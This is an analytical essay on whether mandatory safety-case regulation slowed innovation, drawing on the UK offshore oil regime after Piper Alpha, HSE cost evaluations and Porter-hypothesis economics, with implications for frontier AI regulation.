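# Did Mandatory Safety Cases Slow Innovation? Evidence from Oil, Rail, Defence and Medical Devices, and What It Implies for Frontier AI

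## What a safety-case regime requires and how its effect on innovation can be measured

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Under a safety-case regime, a company must produce one, and in most versions it may not operate until a regulator accepts the case. The British nuclear industry formally adopted the method in 1965, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), and oil, rail, defence and medicine took it up later. It is now used in frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time). Anthropic and Google DeepMind include safety cases in their safety frameworks, and the UK AI Security Institute made them a research agenda in 2024. Some worry that making safety cases compulsory would slow innovation. The older industries have had such rules for decades,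 so in principle their experience can be used to test this.

### Piper Alpha and the Cullen report

The best-documented regime covers oil and gas on the UK continental shelf, the seabed around Britain where British offshore rules apply. It was introduced after Piper Alpha, a North Sea production platform, was destroyed on 6 July 1988. Hydrocarbons leaked, probably from a temporary flange, and exploded. The resulting fires ruptured high-pressure gas pipelines, and much of the platform collapsed into the sea. *The Role of QRA in Offshore Safety Cases* (Pape, 1992) puts the death toll at 165 workers from the platform and two rescuers. Most died from fumes in the accommodation block.

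The accident began when one shift failed to warn the next, as the platform's permit-to-work system required, that maintenance on the equipment was unfinished. Two neighbouring platforms on the same pipelines then kept pumping, which fed the fire. Paterson (2011), in *The Significance of Regulatory Orientation in Occupational Health and Safety Offshore*, traces how the law had left such failures possible. After the drilling rig Sea Gem sank in 1965, killing thirteen people, Parliament passed an act in 1971 that let ministers write detailed safety regulations for offshore installations. These regulations were prescriptive, meaning that they stated which equipment, design or procedure a company must use. Ministers chose secondary legislation because they could amend it quickly as technology changed, but the full set took some eight years to write. The regulations on well control came last, in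 1980, when the Forties, Brent and Piper fields had been producing for at least four years.

Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who led the public inquiry, reported in November 1990. He thought the government's inspections of Piper Alpha "superficial to the point of being of little use". More fundamentally, he objected that prescriptive rules encouraged companies to comply with a list instead of studying their own platform, and dealt badly with dangers that arise when components interact, as they had on Piper Alpha. His 106 recommendations centred on requiring a safety case for every installation and moving offshore safety from the Department of Energy, which also licensed the oil fields, to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator. The energy secretary, John Wakeham, told the Commons on the day of publication that new installations should not start up until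 the regulator had accepted their case (Hansard, 1990).

The British government accepted all 106 recommendations of the Cullen Inquiry into the Piper Alpha disaster. *The Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* came into force on 31 May 1993, and operators of existing platforms had until 30 November 1995 to get a safety case accepted.

### One safety case from start to finish

A company that wants to build a new production platform must follow the rules now in force, *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015*. As the duty holder, the company is legally responsible for producing the safety case and keeping to it. Before it submits its plan for developing the field, it must send the regulator a design notification, early enough to change the design in response to comments. The regulator has three months to comment.

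Mansfield's *Proposed Offshore Safety Cases* divides the analysis into four steps: identify what could go wrong, estimate how likely and how severe it would be, show that the safeguards are adequate, and show that people can still escape if the safeguards fail. For the worst hazards, the company runs a quantified risk assessment, which estimates how often accidents can be expected and how many people they would kill. HSE's original guidance set a benchmark only for the temporary refuge, where the crew gathers during a fire. The refuge had to survive for at least an hour, and the company had to show that the chance of its failing sooner was below about one in a thousand per year. Companies proposed their own criteria for everything else.

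Meeting a benchmark does not finish the argument, because the company must also show that risk is "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The phrase rests on a Court of Appeal judgment of 1949, *Edwards v. National Coal Board*, which HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* quotes. The owner puts the risk on one scale and the money, time and trouble of averting it on the other, and may stop only when the sacrifice is grossly out of proportion to the risk. In UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a draft summary of HSE's view from the onshore pipeline operators' association, the test appears as an inequality. A company may leave a safety measure out if

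costs ÷ benefits > disproportion factor,

where the factor is some number above 1 that depends, among other things, on how large the risk is.

In an invented example, an explosion would breach the refuge once in 2,000 years and kill 40 people, which is 0.02 expected deaths a year. A blast wall would halve the frequency. Over a 25-year life it would save a quarter of a statistical life, worth £500,000 if one values a life at £2 million. The wall costs £2 million, so the ratio of cost to benefit is 4. With a disproportion factor of 3 the company can leave the wall out, but with a factor of 10 it has to build it, even though the refuge meets the one-in-a-thousand benchmark without it. The cost of a safety case therefore depends heavily on a multiplier that no statute fixes. The company bears the burden of proof throughout.

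The company must send the finished case at least six months before it starts operating. The Offshore Major Accident Regulator's *Framework Diagram* (2021) gives assessors 180 days for a production platform and 90 for a mobile rig. In the first fifteen days, a manager reads the case and sends it back if it has little prospect of acceptance. Specialists then each assess one topic. If they find a gap, they raise an "assessment issue", which the company answers in writing, and an inspector can send back an unsatisfactory answer. The regulator's *Competent Authority Portal ('CAP') Industry User Guidance for Safety Cases* (2025) states that resolving such an issue may become a condition of acceptance. On the 180-day timetable, the decision is due between days 176 and 180, though the regulator and the company can agree to extend the deadline.

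Acceptance is the regulator's formal decision that the case is adequate, and operating without it is unlawful. In Pape's account, HSE declares that it is satisfied with the argument, but the operator remains responsible for the platform.

HSE accepted 225 safety cases for existing installations in the first round and refused none, according to Baily (1996) in *Offshore Northern Europe U.K. Offshore Safety Regime Raises New Challenges*. It accepted many of them only after operators had committed to major improvement programmes. The rules therefore took effect mainly through bargaining over the plant, and counting refusals would have missed almost all of that bargaining.

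Once the platform is running, the operator must follow its own safety case or face prosecution. It must also review the case thoroughly at least every five years. The 1992 rules required it to resubmit the whole document every three years, but HSE dropped that requirement in 2005 after noticing, as Paterson reports, that resubmission increasingly felt like a bureaucratic burden and brought less benefit each time. A material change to the platform still needs fresh acceptance, and the operator must give three months' notice. If the regulator orders revisions and then finds them inadequate, it can suspend the case, and the platform must stop operating.

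### Goals, prescriptions and type approval

Cullen wanted prescriptive regulations replaced, as far as possible, with goal-setting ones, which state the safety result required and let the company choose how to achieve it. A prescriptive rule might specify the capacity of a fire pump, while the corresponding goal would be that the crew can survive a fire long enough to escape. A company with a better idea than a pump could use it under the goal-setting rule if it could prove that the idea works, but would have to get the prescriptive rule changed first.

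Under type approval, an authority tests a sample of a design against a published standard, and the manufacturer may then sell any number of identical units, as with most cars. This spreads the cost of approval over the whole production run. An offshore safety case, by contrast, covers one installation in one place, and even moving a production platform to a new location counts as a material change.

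Officials at HSE, the regulator, argued from the start that goal-setting would help innovation. Pape expected it to leave "scope for technical ingenuity", and Baily wrote that it made legislation less likely to be a barrier to innovation, but neither offered a measurement of the effect. Critics agreed that the rules gave companies freedom but disliked the result. Woolfson, in *Safety on North Sea oil platforms is being hampered by free market philosophy*, accused the industry of using the language of goal-setting to resist any specific target.

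Safety-case regimes may also slow new designs in particular. Quantified risk assessment relies on failure records, which new components lack. Mansfield expected sparse offshore data to make some calculated risks unrealistically high, and gave large emergency shutdown valves as an example of equipment with little operating history. ALARP can also be stricter for new designs. Pape pointed out that a safety feature is easier to include in a new design than to fit to an existing platform, so HSE expected new designs to include state-of-the-art safety features. This advances safety technology but also raises the standard that later designs must meet. The text of the rules is not enough to determine which effect is larger.

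### The regimes compared

The same term covers arrangements with very different force.

| Regime | Date | Basis | Who accepts the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| British nuclear licensing | 1965 | Law, through the site licence | Nuclear regulator |
| British onshore chemicals | 1984 | Law | Nobody; companies submitted cases to HSE |
| British offshore oil and gas | 1992 | Law | HSE, now jointly with the energy secretary |
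| British rail | 1994 to 2006 | Law | HSE for the track owner; for train companies the track owner at first, later HSE |
| British defence equipment | 1990s onward | Contract, through defence standards | Ministry of Defence |
| Infusion pumps in the United States | 2010 (draft), 2014 (final) | Guidance | Food and Drug Administration, as part of its ordinary review |
| Health software in England | 2009 onward | National standard with statutory backing | The supplier's and the health provider's own safety officers |

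Operators of major onshore chemical sites wrote documents much like the later offshore safety cases and sent them to HSE. The regulator commented where a case seemed inadequate, but no plant had to wait for its approval. Some in the oil industry wanted the same arrangement offshore. Barrell, writing for HSE's offshore division in *Control of Major Hazards Offshore*, replied that it made no sense to demand a demonstration of safety and then decline to say whether it succeeded. He added that offshore workers, isolated and exposed, deserved the extra assurance. A study of delay needs to distinguish the two designs, because both make operators spend money on writing a case, but only a requirement to wait for acceptance can by itself hold up a finished project.

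### What to measure

Almost no one has directly measured innovation under safety-case regimes. The existing evidence covers related outcomes, and it is easy to mistake evidence about one outcome for evidence about another.

The cost of a safety case includes both the price of writing it (analysts, consultants, management time and regulators' fees) and remedial cost, the money a company spends changing its plant or product because of what the case revealed. HSE's early estimate for complying with the offshore safety-case rules was £1.2 to £1.4 billion, but the effect on innovation is hard to judge without knowing how that total was split. The split matters because remedial spending on something like a blast wall buys safety, while paperwork that changes nothing is waste. There was some waste, according to the US Chemical Safety Board's copy of *Quantified Risk Assessment (QRA) the HSE offshore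 experience*, which reports that complex risk calculations were absorbing considerable resources at companies and at HSE while doubts about their value persisted.

Delay is how much later a product or project starts than it otherwise would have. The six-month offshore review need not delay production, because a platform takes years to build and the regulator can review the safety case during construction. It causes delay when the safety case is the last thing unfinished, or when questions raised in the fifth month force a redesign. A review of the same length should cause more delay in an industry whose products take months to develop, because less of the review can overlap with development.

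Entry and concentration depend partly on which firms can afford to take part. Much of the expense of learning to write a safety case is fixed, so a company with ten platforms can spread it across them by reusing its methods and staff. Pape acknowledged that not every company could do the risk calculations in-house, but small firms can pay consultants to do them. To measure the effect, researchers can count how many firms enter the industry, leave it or are sold.

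Changes in the direction of innovation are the hardest to observe. Without changing the total amount of research, a regime might shift it towards safer evacuation systems, for example, or away from equipment with no failure record. To measure that shift, one would want to know which designs engineers dropped before anyone wrote them down.

Safety is hard to measure because major accidents are rare. Deaths and injuries are actual outcomes, but there may be too few to show a trend. Estimates of risk are plentiful, but they change with their assumptions. HSE's estimate that the regime had cut average individual risk by about 70 per cent, which Baily cites, came from a sample of operators' own figures. Risk may well have fallen, but the estimate does not measure actual deaths.

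### The missing comparison

Measuring the effect on each of these outcomes requires knowing what would have happened without the safety-case requirement (the counterfactual). The way governments adopt these regimes makes that hard to know.

Governments adopt safety-case regimes after disasters. Barrell traces the 1984 chemical rules to the explosion that killed 28 workers at a chemical plant at Flixborough in 1974 and the dioxin release at Seveso in Italy in 1976, and the 1992 offshore rules to Piper Alpha. Any year after the Piper Alpha disaster in 1988 was likely to look safer than 1988, whatever Parliament did. Companies would also have spent money without a new law, since they had just watched a competitor lose a platform and 167 people. The government brought in regulations on emergency shutdown valves before Lord Cullen reported on the disaster, and on the day he reported, its director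 of safety wrote to the industry asking for immediate action. If an operator fitted a valve in 1990 and described it in a safety case in 1993, an accountant could justify either counting its cost towards the regime or leaving it out.

The safety case was also introduced alongside other changes. Offshore safety moved to a new regulator, whose staff grew from about 100 in April 1991 to 226 a year later. The government planned to raise its budget from £13 million in 1990/91 to £35 million in 1994/95. A separate 1992 act protected offshore safety representatives from dismissal for doing their job, and new goal-setting regulations followed between 1995 and 1998. If accidents fell, the increase in inspectors might explain the fall just as well as better safety arguments would.

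Meanwhile, the industries were changing. The oil price roughly halved in 1986 and fell to about ten dollars a barrel at the end of 1998, low enough to stop projects under any rules. Offshore operators launched a joint cost-cutting programme in the 1990s and adopted horizontal drilling and subsea wells. Baily noted that by 1996 market conditions and new approaches had changed the North Sea so much that companies were already reconsidering measures they had promised in their safety cases. The effects are even harder to separate in rail, because the safety-case rules and the break-up of British Rail both began in 1994.

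A simple before-and-after comparison therefore attributes the effects of everything else that happened in those years to the safety case. Comparing countries helps control for the oil price and the technology, which were common to all of them. The United States kept detailed prescriptive rules offshore throughout this period, but it had no disaster comparable to Piper Alpha until 2010, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the British rules from that of the disaster. Rail allows a different test, because Britain withdrew the requirement there in 2006 without a catastrophe to prompt it.

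## What economic theory predicts about delay, cost and entry

A safety-case requirement could either discourage or encourage innovation. Each case has a fixed cost, the company may have to wait for acceptance, and it cannot be sure what the regulator will accept, all of which usually discourage innovation. If the rules are goal-setting, however, the company may also use methods that a prescriptive rule would exclude, and this freedom encourages innovation. Theory alone cannot determine which effect is larger, but it does predict which companies and products the requirement should harm most, and researchers can test those predictions.

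### The fixed cost of a case

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company's first safety case costs £2 million and each further case for a similar unit costs £0.2 million, because the company can reuse most of the analysis. A company with one unit pays £2 million per unit, while a company with ten pays £3.8 million in total, or £0.38 million per unit. The smaller company pays £1.62 million more per unit. That difference is about 0.3 per cent of the value of a £500 million production platform, which hardly matters, but almost a third of the value of a £5 million product.

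The same costs discourage new designs, even inside a large company. Later safety cases are cheap only because the later units resemble the first. If the company changes the design so much that the old analysis no longer applies, it pays £2 million again, which is £1.8 million more than if it had kept the existing design. It would therefore lose money by making an improvement worth £1 million.

Banking offers some evidence of the effect on small firms. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues against deregulating AI but concedes that the Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking law passed after the 2008 financial crisis, burdened small banks disproportionately. Ninety per cent of them reported higher compliance costs, and many stopped offering some mortgages and credit lines. The 90 per cent figure alone is weak evidence of a disproportionate burden, since large banks may have reported increases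 just as often. The withdrawn products are better evidence, because a bank that writes few mortgages has few over which to spread the cost of complying.

An industry can lose some firms without becoming less innovative. The OECD notes that under environmental rules, some firms may leave while others enter with disruptive technologies, and production may shift towards more productive firms. But if the rules also make entry harder, competition may weaken and productivity may fall.

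### Waiting time

Take another invented example, a finished project whose future profits are worth £100 million today. The company uses a discount rate of 10 per cent a year, meaning that it values a pound received next year at about 91p now. If the project starts six months late, its value falls to

£100 million ÷ 1.10^0.5 = £95.3 million.

The delay costs about £4.7 million, compared with £1 million for writing a safety-case document. Even a delay of five and a half weeks would cost as much as the document. A study that counts only consultants' fees could therefore miss most of the cost, if the safety case caused the delay.

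Delay costs more when a product goes out of date. An oil operator delayed by six months still has the oil to sell, so its income arrives late but is not lost. Suppose a product would sell at a steady rate for 24 months before a rival's next model replaces it on a fixed date. A six-month delay shortens the sales period to 18 months and cuts revenue by a quarter. If development cost 80 per cent of the revenue expected without the delay, the company makes a loss instead of a profit. A company that foresaw the delay would not have developed the product, so the product would not appear in any statistics on approval times.

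Waiting can also discourage small changes to a plant that is already running. Porter and van der Linde (1995), in *Toward a New Conception of the Environment-Competitiveness Relationship*, criticised American air-pollution permits for this reason. A firm had to revise its permit extensively for any change to its production process that might affect air quality, however small the likely effect. In their view this deterred innovation and kept regulators from more important work. The offshore rules reduce the problem by requiring fresh acceptance only for material changes, so how much they discourage small changes depends on how companies and inspectors interpret "material".

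### Uncertainty about what the regulator will accept

Uncertainty can delay a project even when it leaves the expected cost unchanged. For example, suppose a company can spend £80 million on a plant that will be worth £100 million. The regulator is equally likely to require no modifications or £30 million of them. The modifications cost £15 million on average, so building now brings an expected profit of £5 million.

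However, a rival is about to submit a similar design, and within a year the company will learn from the rival's case what the regulator requires. If the company waits, it can drop the project if the requirements are unfavourable. Waiting gives it a one-in-two chance of earning £20 million in a year's time, which is worth £9.1 million today, so it waits. If the regulator had announced £15 million of modifications at the start, the company would have built at once. If the rival reasons the same way, neither company will go first.

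According to *Unsnarling the Red Tape* (2026), accumulated rules and procedural uncertainty may reduce experimentation, delay the adoption of technology and weaken incentives to enter a market. The paper's example is automated track inspection on freight railways, which can improve safety and efficiency but has met regulatory barriers.

Uncertainty about safety cases should matter most for the first design of its kind and fade as the regulator's decisions accumulate. HSE refused none of the first offshore cases, so the uncertainty for operators there was how much remedial work acceptance would require. Regulation can also remove uncertainty for some companies. Porter and van der Linde argued that it makes investment in environmental improvements less risky. A maker of gas detectors might also invest more if it knew that every operator had to justify its detection system.

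### Freedom to use new methods

A prescriptive rule can make a better method worthless to the company that invents it. Under the older American rules on sulphur dioxide, power stations had to remove 70 or 90 per cent of the gas, depending on their coal, and had no reason to improve their scrubbers (the devices that remove it) beyond that. A 1990 law introduced tradable emission allowances instead. *The Porter Hypothesis at 20* (Ambec, Cohen and colleagues, 2011) reports that companies then switched to coal with less sulphur and found new ways of blending fuels, and that the scrubber market also became more innovative.

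Porter and van der Linde pointed out that a fixed goal can also hold technology back, because a company that has met it gains nothing by going further. Under ALARP, by contrast, when somebody invents a cheaper safety measure, its cost may no longer be grossly disproportionate to its benefit, and operators then have to install it. This creates demand for equipment suppliers, but it also gives operators a reason not to search hard for cheap measures themselves, because they may have to install any they find on all their platforms.

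Letting companies choose their method also tends to increase uncertainty. A company that fits the prescribed fire pump knows that it complies, whereas one that proposes something better has to persuade an assessor. Porter and van der Linde wanted regulators to leave the method to industry and to minimise uncertainty at every stage. A safety-case regime meets the first aim better than the second. Both seem to matter. Ambec and colleagues cite work by Johnstone and others which found that the flexibility and the stability of environmental policy each affected innovation, separately from how strict the policy was. But its measures came from a World Economic Forum survey, so they reflect opinions about the rules.

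### The Porter hypothesis

Porter and van der Linde also argued that well-designed environmental regulation can trigger innovation whose savings offset part of the cost of complying, or even exceed it. This is now known as the Porter hypothesis. They reasoned that managers have limited attention and overlook profitable improvements until a strict rule prompts them to search. One of their examples is the Robbins Company, a Massachusetts jewellery maker that faced closure for breaching its discharge permits. It installed a system that purified and recycled its plating water. The system cost $220,000, against about $500,000 for a conventional treatment plant, and saved more than $115,000 a year. The cleaner water also led to fewer rejects.

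The equivalent claim for safety cases would be that a company forced to study its own platform, as Cullen wanted, finds faults that were costing it money as well as endangering the crew.

Palmer, Oates and Portney (1995), in *Tightening Environmental Standards*, replied that such offsets are special cases and tiny compared with the cost of pollution control. They put US spending in 1992 at $102 billion and offsets at less than $2 billion, according to Wilson Quarterly's *Do Green Regulations Pay?* Porter and van der Linde relied on individual success stories and acknowledged that nobody had made a broad tabulation.

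There is also a theoretical objection that a company should not need a law to make it adopt a profitable improvement. Ambec and colleagues collect several answers. For example, a manager may keep putting off a change because the trouble comes now and the benefit later, or firms may spend too little on research because competitors copy the results. These answers show that regulation could pay for itself, but not that it often does.

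Later researchers split the Porter hypothesis into weak, strong and narrow versions. The weak version, which has the best support, holds only that regulation stimulates innovation in the area it covers. *Revisiting the Porter hypothesis* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) pooled 58 papers and found that environmental regulation generally increased green innovation. Total innovation may not have risen, however, because companies may have moved engineers from other projects. Ambec and colleagues cite a study by Jaffe and Palmer in which a 1 per cent rise in pollution-control costs was associated with a 0.15 per cent rise in research spending but no significant change in the total number of patents.

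The evidence is weaker for the strong version, which holds that the innovation more than pays for the regulation. *The Impact of Environmental Regulation on Firm and Country Competitiveness* (Cohen and Tubb, 2018) gathered more than 2,000 estimates from 103 publications, and the most common result was no statistically significant effect. Cohen and Tubb consider their findings consistent with the strong version because positive effects were more likely for whole countries and regions than for single firms. But a small or absent effect would also produce mostly insignificant results.

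Lanoie, Laurent-Lucchetti and colleagues (2011), in *Environmental Policy, Innovation and Performance*, tested how environmental regulation affects innovation and, through it, business performance. Ambec and colleagues describe the data as an OECD survey of more than 4,000 companies in seven countries. Stricter regulation was associated with more environmental innovation, which in turn improved business performance, but not by enough to make up for the direct cost of the rules. It seems most plausible that, in general, innovation offsets some but not all of the direct cost of regulation.

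The narrow version of the Porter hypothesis matters most for safety cases, since it holds that flexible rules produce more innovation than prescriptive ones. Lah and Kotnik (2025), in *Empirical evaluation of the Porter hypothesis*, reviewed 84 highly cited papers and found that researchers had tested this version least, and had rejected it and the strong version much more often than the weak one. But many of the tests compare taxes or tradable permits with standards of any kind, rather than goal-based rules with prescriptive ones. Lanoie and colleagues came closest to that second comparison, and their results favoured performance standards over technology standards.

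Safety rules may produce fewer offsetting savings than pollution rules do. Pollution is often wasted raw material, so reducing it can save money every day, while preventing a rare explosion saves money only on average over many years, unless the same repair also prevents shutdowns. The environmental studies also provide little evidence about delay, because most of them measure how strict or expensive the rules are. *Market-based environmental regulation and competitiveness* (Mansouri and Tounsi, 2026) found that environmental taxes raised productivity and research spending in developed economies, but companies can pay a tax without waiting for approval.

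### French firms near a size threshold

Some of the best recent evidence on how regulation in general affects innovation comes from French labour law. A firm that reaches 50 employees must set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3 per cent of payroll, create a health and safety committee and appoint a union representative. *The impact of regulation on innovation* (Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, 2023) used this threshold to test whether firms innovate less when growth would bring them under the rules. It matched patents to tax records between 1994 and 2007 for 182,347 firms with 10 to 100 employees at the start.

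The share of firms with a patent rises almost in a straight line with size, then drops just below 50 employees. Aghion and colleagues explain the drop with a model in which the rules that apply from 50 employees act as a tax on all of a firm's profits. Firms in the model grow by adding products, and a firm with 50 employees has about fourteen. A firm with thirteen products that invents another therefore pays the tax on all fourteen. At the estimated rate of 2.6 per cent, the tax equals more than a third of the new product's profit.

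Firms just below the threshold might differ from others for reasons unrelated to it. Aghion and colleagues therefore also looked at 20,640 exporting manufacturers when foreign demand for their products grew. Patents generally increased two years later, but significantly less at firms with 45 to 49 employees. Since the demand came from abroad, differences between the firms are less likely to explain this.

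To estimate the total effect, they compared how steeply patenting rises with firm size above and below the threshold. The slope above was 0.949 times the slope below. In their model that ratio equals (1 − τ)², where τ is the tax rate, so the tax rate is 2.6 per cent. A tax of this size lowers innovation in the whole economy by 5.7 per cent and annual growth from about 1.7 to 1.6 per cent. About four-fifths of the loss comes from existing firms innovating less, and only a tenth from fewer firms entering.

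The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. Statistical error in the tax rate alone spreads the middle half of the estimates from 1 to 10.5 per cent. The model also treats the rules only as a cost, so it leaves out any benefit to workers.

The loss was confined to incremental innovation. Among the most-cited tenth of patents, the drop below 50 employees is barely visible, presumably because a firm that is going to cross the threshold wants a large gain in return. The fixed cost of a safety case should likewise deter small improvements more than large ones. Unlike a works council, however, a safety-case regulator has to approve the design itself. This may also deter radical designs, which lack failure records and face the least predictable review.

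### Predictions for safety cases

These arguments lead to several predictions that evidence from the regulated industries could contradict:

- Delay should cost most where acceptance is the last step before use and where products go out of date quickly. It should cost little in offshore oil if the review overlaps with construction, and nothing under the 1984 chemical rules, which required no acceptance.
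- Small operators should leave or sell to larger ones, especially where a case is expensive relative to the unit it covers. This should be weaker where consultants can sell small firms the same analysis cheaply.
- Approval should take longest, and vary most, for the first cases of a kind. If new designs still take much longer than familiar ones after decades of decisions, missing evidence about the equipment is a likelier cause than inexperience with the procedure.
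- Companies under goal-setting rules should adopt new methods earlier, and use a wider range of them, than similar companies under prescriptive rules.
- If regulators expect more of new designs than of old ones, operators should keep old plant running longer. American air-pollution rules, which were stricter for new sources, significantly increased the age of power-station equipment in the 1970s, according to a study that Ambec and colleagues cite.
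- Actual costs should be lower than forecasts, because forecasts tend to assume that nobody finds a cheaper way to comply. Porter and van der Linde give the example of paper mills, where the industry predicted $16.40 a ton and the actual cost was $4.00 to $5.50. The gap may be smaller offshore, where the early estimate came from the regulator, which had less reason to exaggerate.
- Any benefits to productivity should arrive after the costs. In a study of 17 manufacturing sectors in Quebec, also cited by Ambec and colleagues, stricter environmental rules reduced productivity in the first year but more than made up the loss by the fourth. A review soon after a regime begins would find mainly the costs.
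- If safety cases pay for themselves, companies should keep doing much of the same analysis after the law stops requiring it, unless some other rule still obliges them to. If the cases are mostly paperwork, companies should stop.

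## What the official surveys found about costs in offshore oil

HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) gives the fullest official figures on the cost of safety cases. The estimate of £1.2 to £1.4 billion mentioned earlier comes from this report, which also shows how companies divided the money between writing safety cases and changing their platforms. In 2019 HSE surveyed the industry again about a later revision of the rules. Neither survey included questions about innovation, but both are relevant to several of the predictions in the previous section.

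### How the 1995 evaluation was done

The evaluation combined five studies. Researchers at the University of Aberdeen did three of them for HSE. They interviewed 78 managers at 25 companies, of which 21 were duty holders (16 oil and gas operators and five owners of mobile drilling rigs). Nineteen of the duty holders supplied usable cost figures. The researchers also gave questionnaires to offshore workers at heliports and on flights to Shetland, and 1,102 replied. HSE staff did the other two, which examined the regulator's assessment records and the calculated risk on 13 installations.

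HSE was evaluating its own rules, so it had an interest in a favourable result. It reduced this problem by letting the researchers choose the companies and keep their answers anonymous. A more serious weakness is that three of the smaller companies could not take part because their managers were too busy. These companies may well have found safety cases hardest to afford, so the survey probably understates the burden on small firms.

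The cost figures also depend on what companies could reconstruct from accounts going back to 1988. The interviews took place between February and April 1995, so most of the spending reported for that year was a projection.

### Where the money went

The researchers estimated that the rules had cost the whole industry between £1,189 million and £1,355 million by the end of 1995, at 1995 prices. They reached this estimate by adding about 12 to 28 per cent to the nineteen respondents' figures to cover the rest of the industry.

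HSE's economists had forecast £1,228 million to £2,048 million for the same period. The midpoint of the actual cost was a little over a fifth below the midpoint of the forecast. This fits the prediction that forecasts tend to be too high, but the gap is much smaller than the one for American paper mills. It would have been slightly smaller if every company had counted its managers' time. Only six oil companies did so, and the researchers thought a full count would add about £100 million to the total safety spending that followed Piper Alpha, with perhaps half of that £100 million due to the safety case.

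The respondents divided their spending between 1992 and 1995 as follows:

| Spending by nineteen duty holders, 1992 to 1995 | £ million (rounded) | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Writing safety cases | 135 | 14% |
| Changes to plant | 780 | 80% |
| – temporary refuges | 202 | |
| – moving or separating accommodation | 121 | |
| – shutdown and subsea isolation valves | 78 | |
| – gas detection | 70 | |
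| – fire protection | 42 | |
| – evacuation, escape and rescue | 28 | |
| – other changes | 240 | |
| Safety management, staff and training | 57 | 6% |
| Total | 971 | |

For every pound that these companies spent on writing safety cases, they spent nearly six on their platforms and rigs. An estimate based only on the cost of the documents would therefore miss about six-sevenths of the total. Most of the safety improvement came from the spending on platforms and rigs.

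The respondents spent £102 million on safety case documents for existing installations. The whole industry submitted 216 of these, so the respondents spent an average of at least £470,000 on each.

Remedial work made up a high share of the cost partly because the platforms were old. Companies were bringing a whole generation of installations up to a new standard within a few years. Remedial costs will probably fall once companies design new platforms with the safety case in mind.

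### What companies would have spent anyway

The same nineteen duty holders had already spent £878 million between 1988 and 1992, before the safety case regulations took effect. More than half of this went on emergency shutdown valves, which separate regulations required from 1989. The researchers did not count these early valves as a cost of the safety case.

Some of the early spending was voluntary. Oil & Gas Journal's *U.K. Pressing Campaign to Improve Offshore Safety* reports that operators' own assessments after Piper Alpha led them to install another 57 subsea isolation systems, at a cost of more than £250 million. These companies would presumably have kept spending something on safety after 1992 even without a safety-case law.

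It is very hard to say how much of the cost came from the regulations. HSE describes the £971 million as the result of both Cullen's recommendations and the regulations, and many respondents told the researchers they struggled to separate the two. When the researchers asked what had changed companies' systems for managing safety, nine of the 21 said the regulations had influenced them directly. Ten of the other twelve gave the Cullen report as the main influence, and one manager called the arrival of the regulations a "happy coincidence".

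The estimate is too high if companies would have made some of the changes anyway, and too low if it misses work they did early because they knew the law was coming. The first error is probably larger, given how much companies spent voluntarily, but the survey data can't confirm this.

Until 1996, part of the regime required each installation to have a certificate of fitness. An amendment then replaced the certificate with verification, in which an independent specialist checks safety-critical equipment. HSE's later study, *An evaluation of current legislative requirements for verification*, tried to compare the costs and benefits of verification with those of the old certificates, had they continued. The researchers found too little cost data for a meaningful comparison and could not separate the effects of verification from those of other changes at the time, so they interviewed people in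 the industry instead. Since they could not isolate the cost of one requirement with a clear predecessor, the 1995 estimate for the whole regime should be treated as a rough judgement.

### Financial benefits

Companies reported less than £20 million in financial benefits between 1988 and 1995, under 2 per cent of what the rules had cost them. HSE had expected the benefits to start slowly. It forecast benefits of £2.6 to £4.6 billion over the fifteen years to 2006, against costs of about £1.6 to £2.4 billion, a large part of which companies had paid by 1995. HSE expected £1.1 billion of the benefits to come from a lower risk of catastrophe and the rest from fewer ordinary accidents, as companies managed safety better.

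In interviews, every company also reported benefits it could not quantify, such as less time with the plant shut down. Managers found quantified risk assessment useful for planning maintenance, and some had used it to drop costly procedures. However, only a minority thought the changes in safety management had made operations more efficient, and several complained that supervisors now had more paperwork. This is weak support at best for the idea that safety cases pay for themselves, although 1995 was too early to test it.

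Companies' practices abroad are better evidence, because British law did not apply there. Fifteen of the sixteen operators said that the regulations had benefited their overseas operations, and three large oil companies had applied the safety-case approach worldwide. Some companies adopted the whole system, while others kept its essential elements with less detail than in Britain. One would expect this pattern if the analysis was worth paying for but some of the documentation was not. However, a large company may find it cheaper to run one system everywhere, even if that system is not worth its full cost.

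### Risk on thirteen installations

HSE based its estimate that risk would fall by about 70 per cent on thirteen safety cases that gave risk figures for before and after the planned improvements. About 8 per cent of the offshore workforce, 2,254 people, worked on the installations covered. The companies' calculations implied four deaths a year among these workers before the improvements and 1.19 afterwards.

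Three old platforms accounted for 82 per cent of the reduction. They were already undergoing major modification, partly for commercial reasons, so the reduction cannot all be attributed to the safety case. The same figures imply that expected deaths fell by roughly half on the other ten installations. One of these had started production only in 1993, so its designers probably knew about Piper Alpha from the start, yet work on its safety case still revealed a way to cut individual risk by 60 per cent.

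The absolute numbers look too high. If the whole offshore workforce had faced the average risk calculated for these thirteen installations, about 50 people would have died each year, equivalent to a Piper Alpha every three or four years. Britain had suffered one disaster on that scale in more than twenty years of offshore production. Either these installations were much more dangerous than average or the calculations exaggerated the risk. HSE argued that many of the errors would cancel out in a comparison of before and after. That is reasonable for the percentage change but not for the number of lives saved.

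Workers' answers were favourable too. Seventy-two per cent said the need for an accepted safety case made them more confident that someone was managing or reducing the risks, and only eight people felt less confident. But almost a quarter believed safety cases were instructions from HSE to make improvements, so some of the confidence may have come from a misunderstanding.

### Delay and negotiation

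The first round of safety cases interrupted almost no existing operations. Companies submitted all 216 cases by the November 1993 deadline, and the rules let their installations keep operating for another two years while HSE assessed the cases. By the end of March 1995, HSE had completed 92 of the 118 assessments it had planned to finish by then, and had accepted 89 cases. HSE still had well over half of the cases to assess in the last eight months, but Baily reports that operators completed the programme in November 1995. If the law had required installations to have an accepted case from the first day, much of the North Sea would have had to stop producing.

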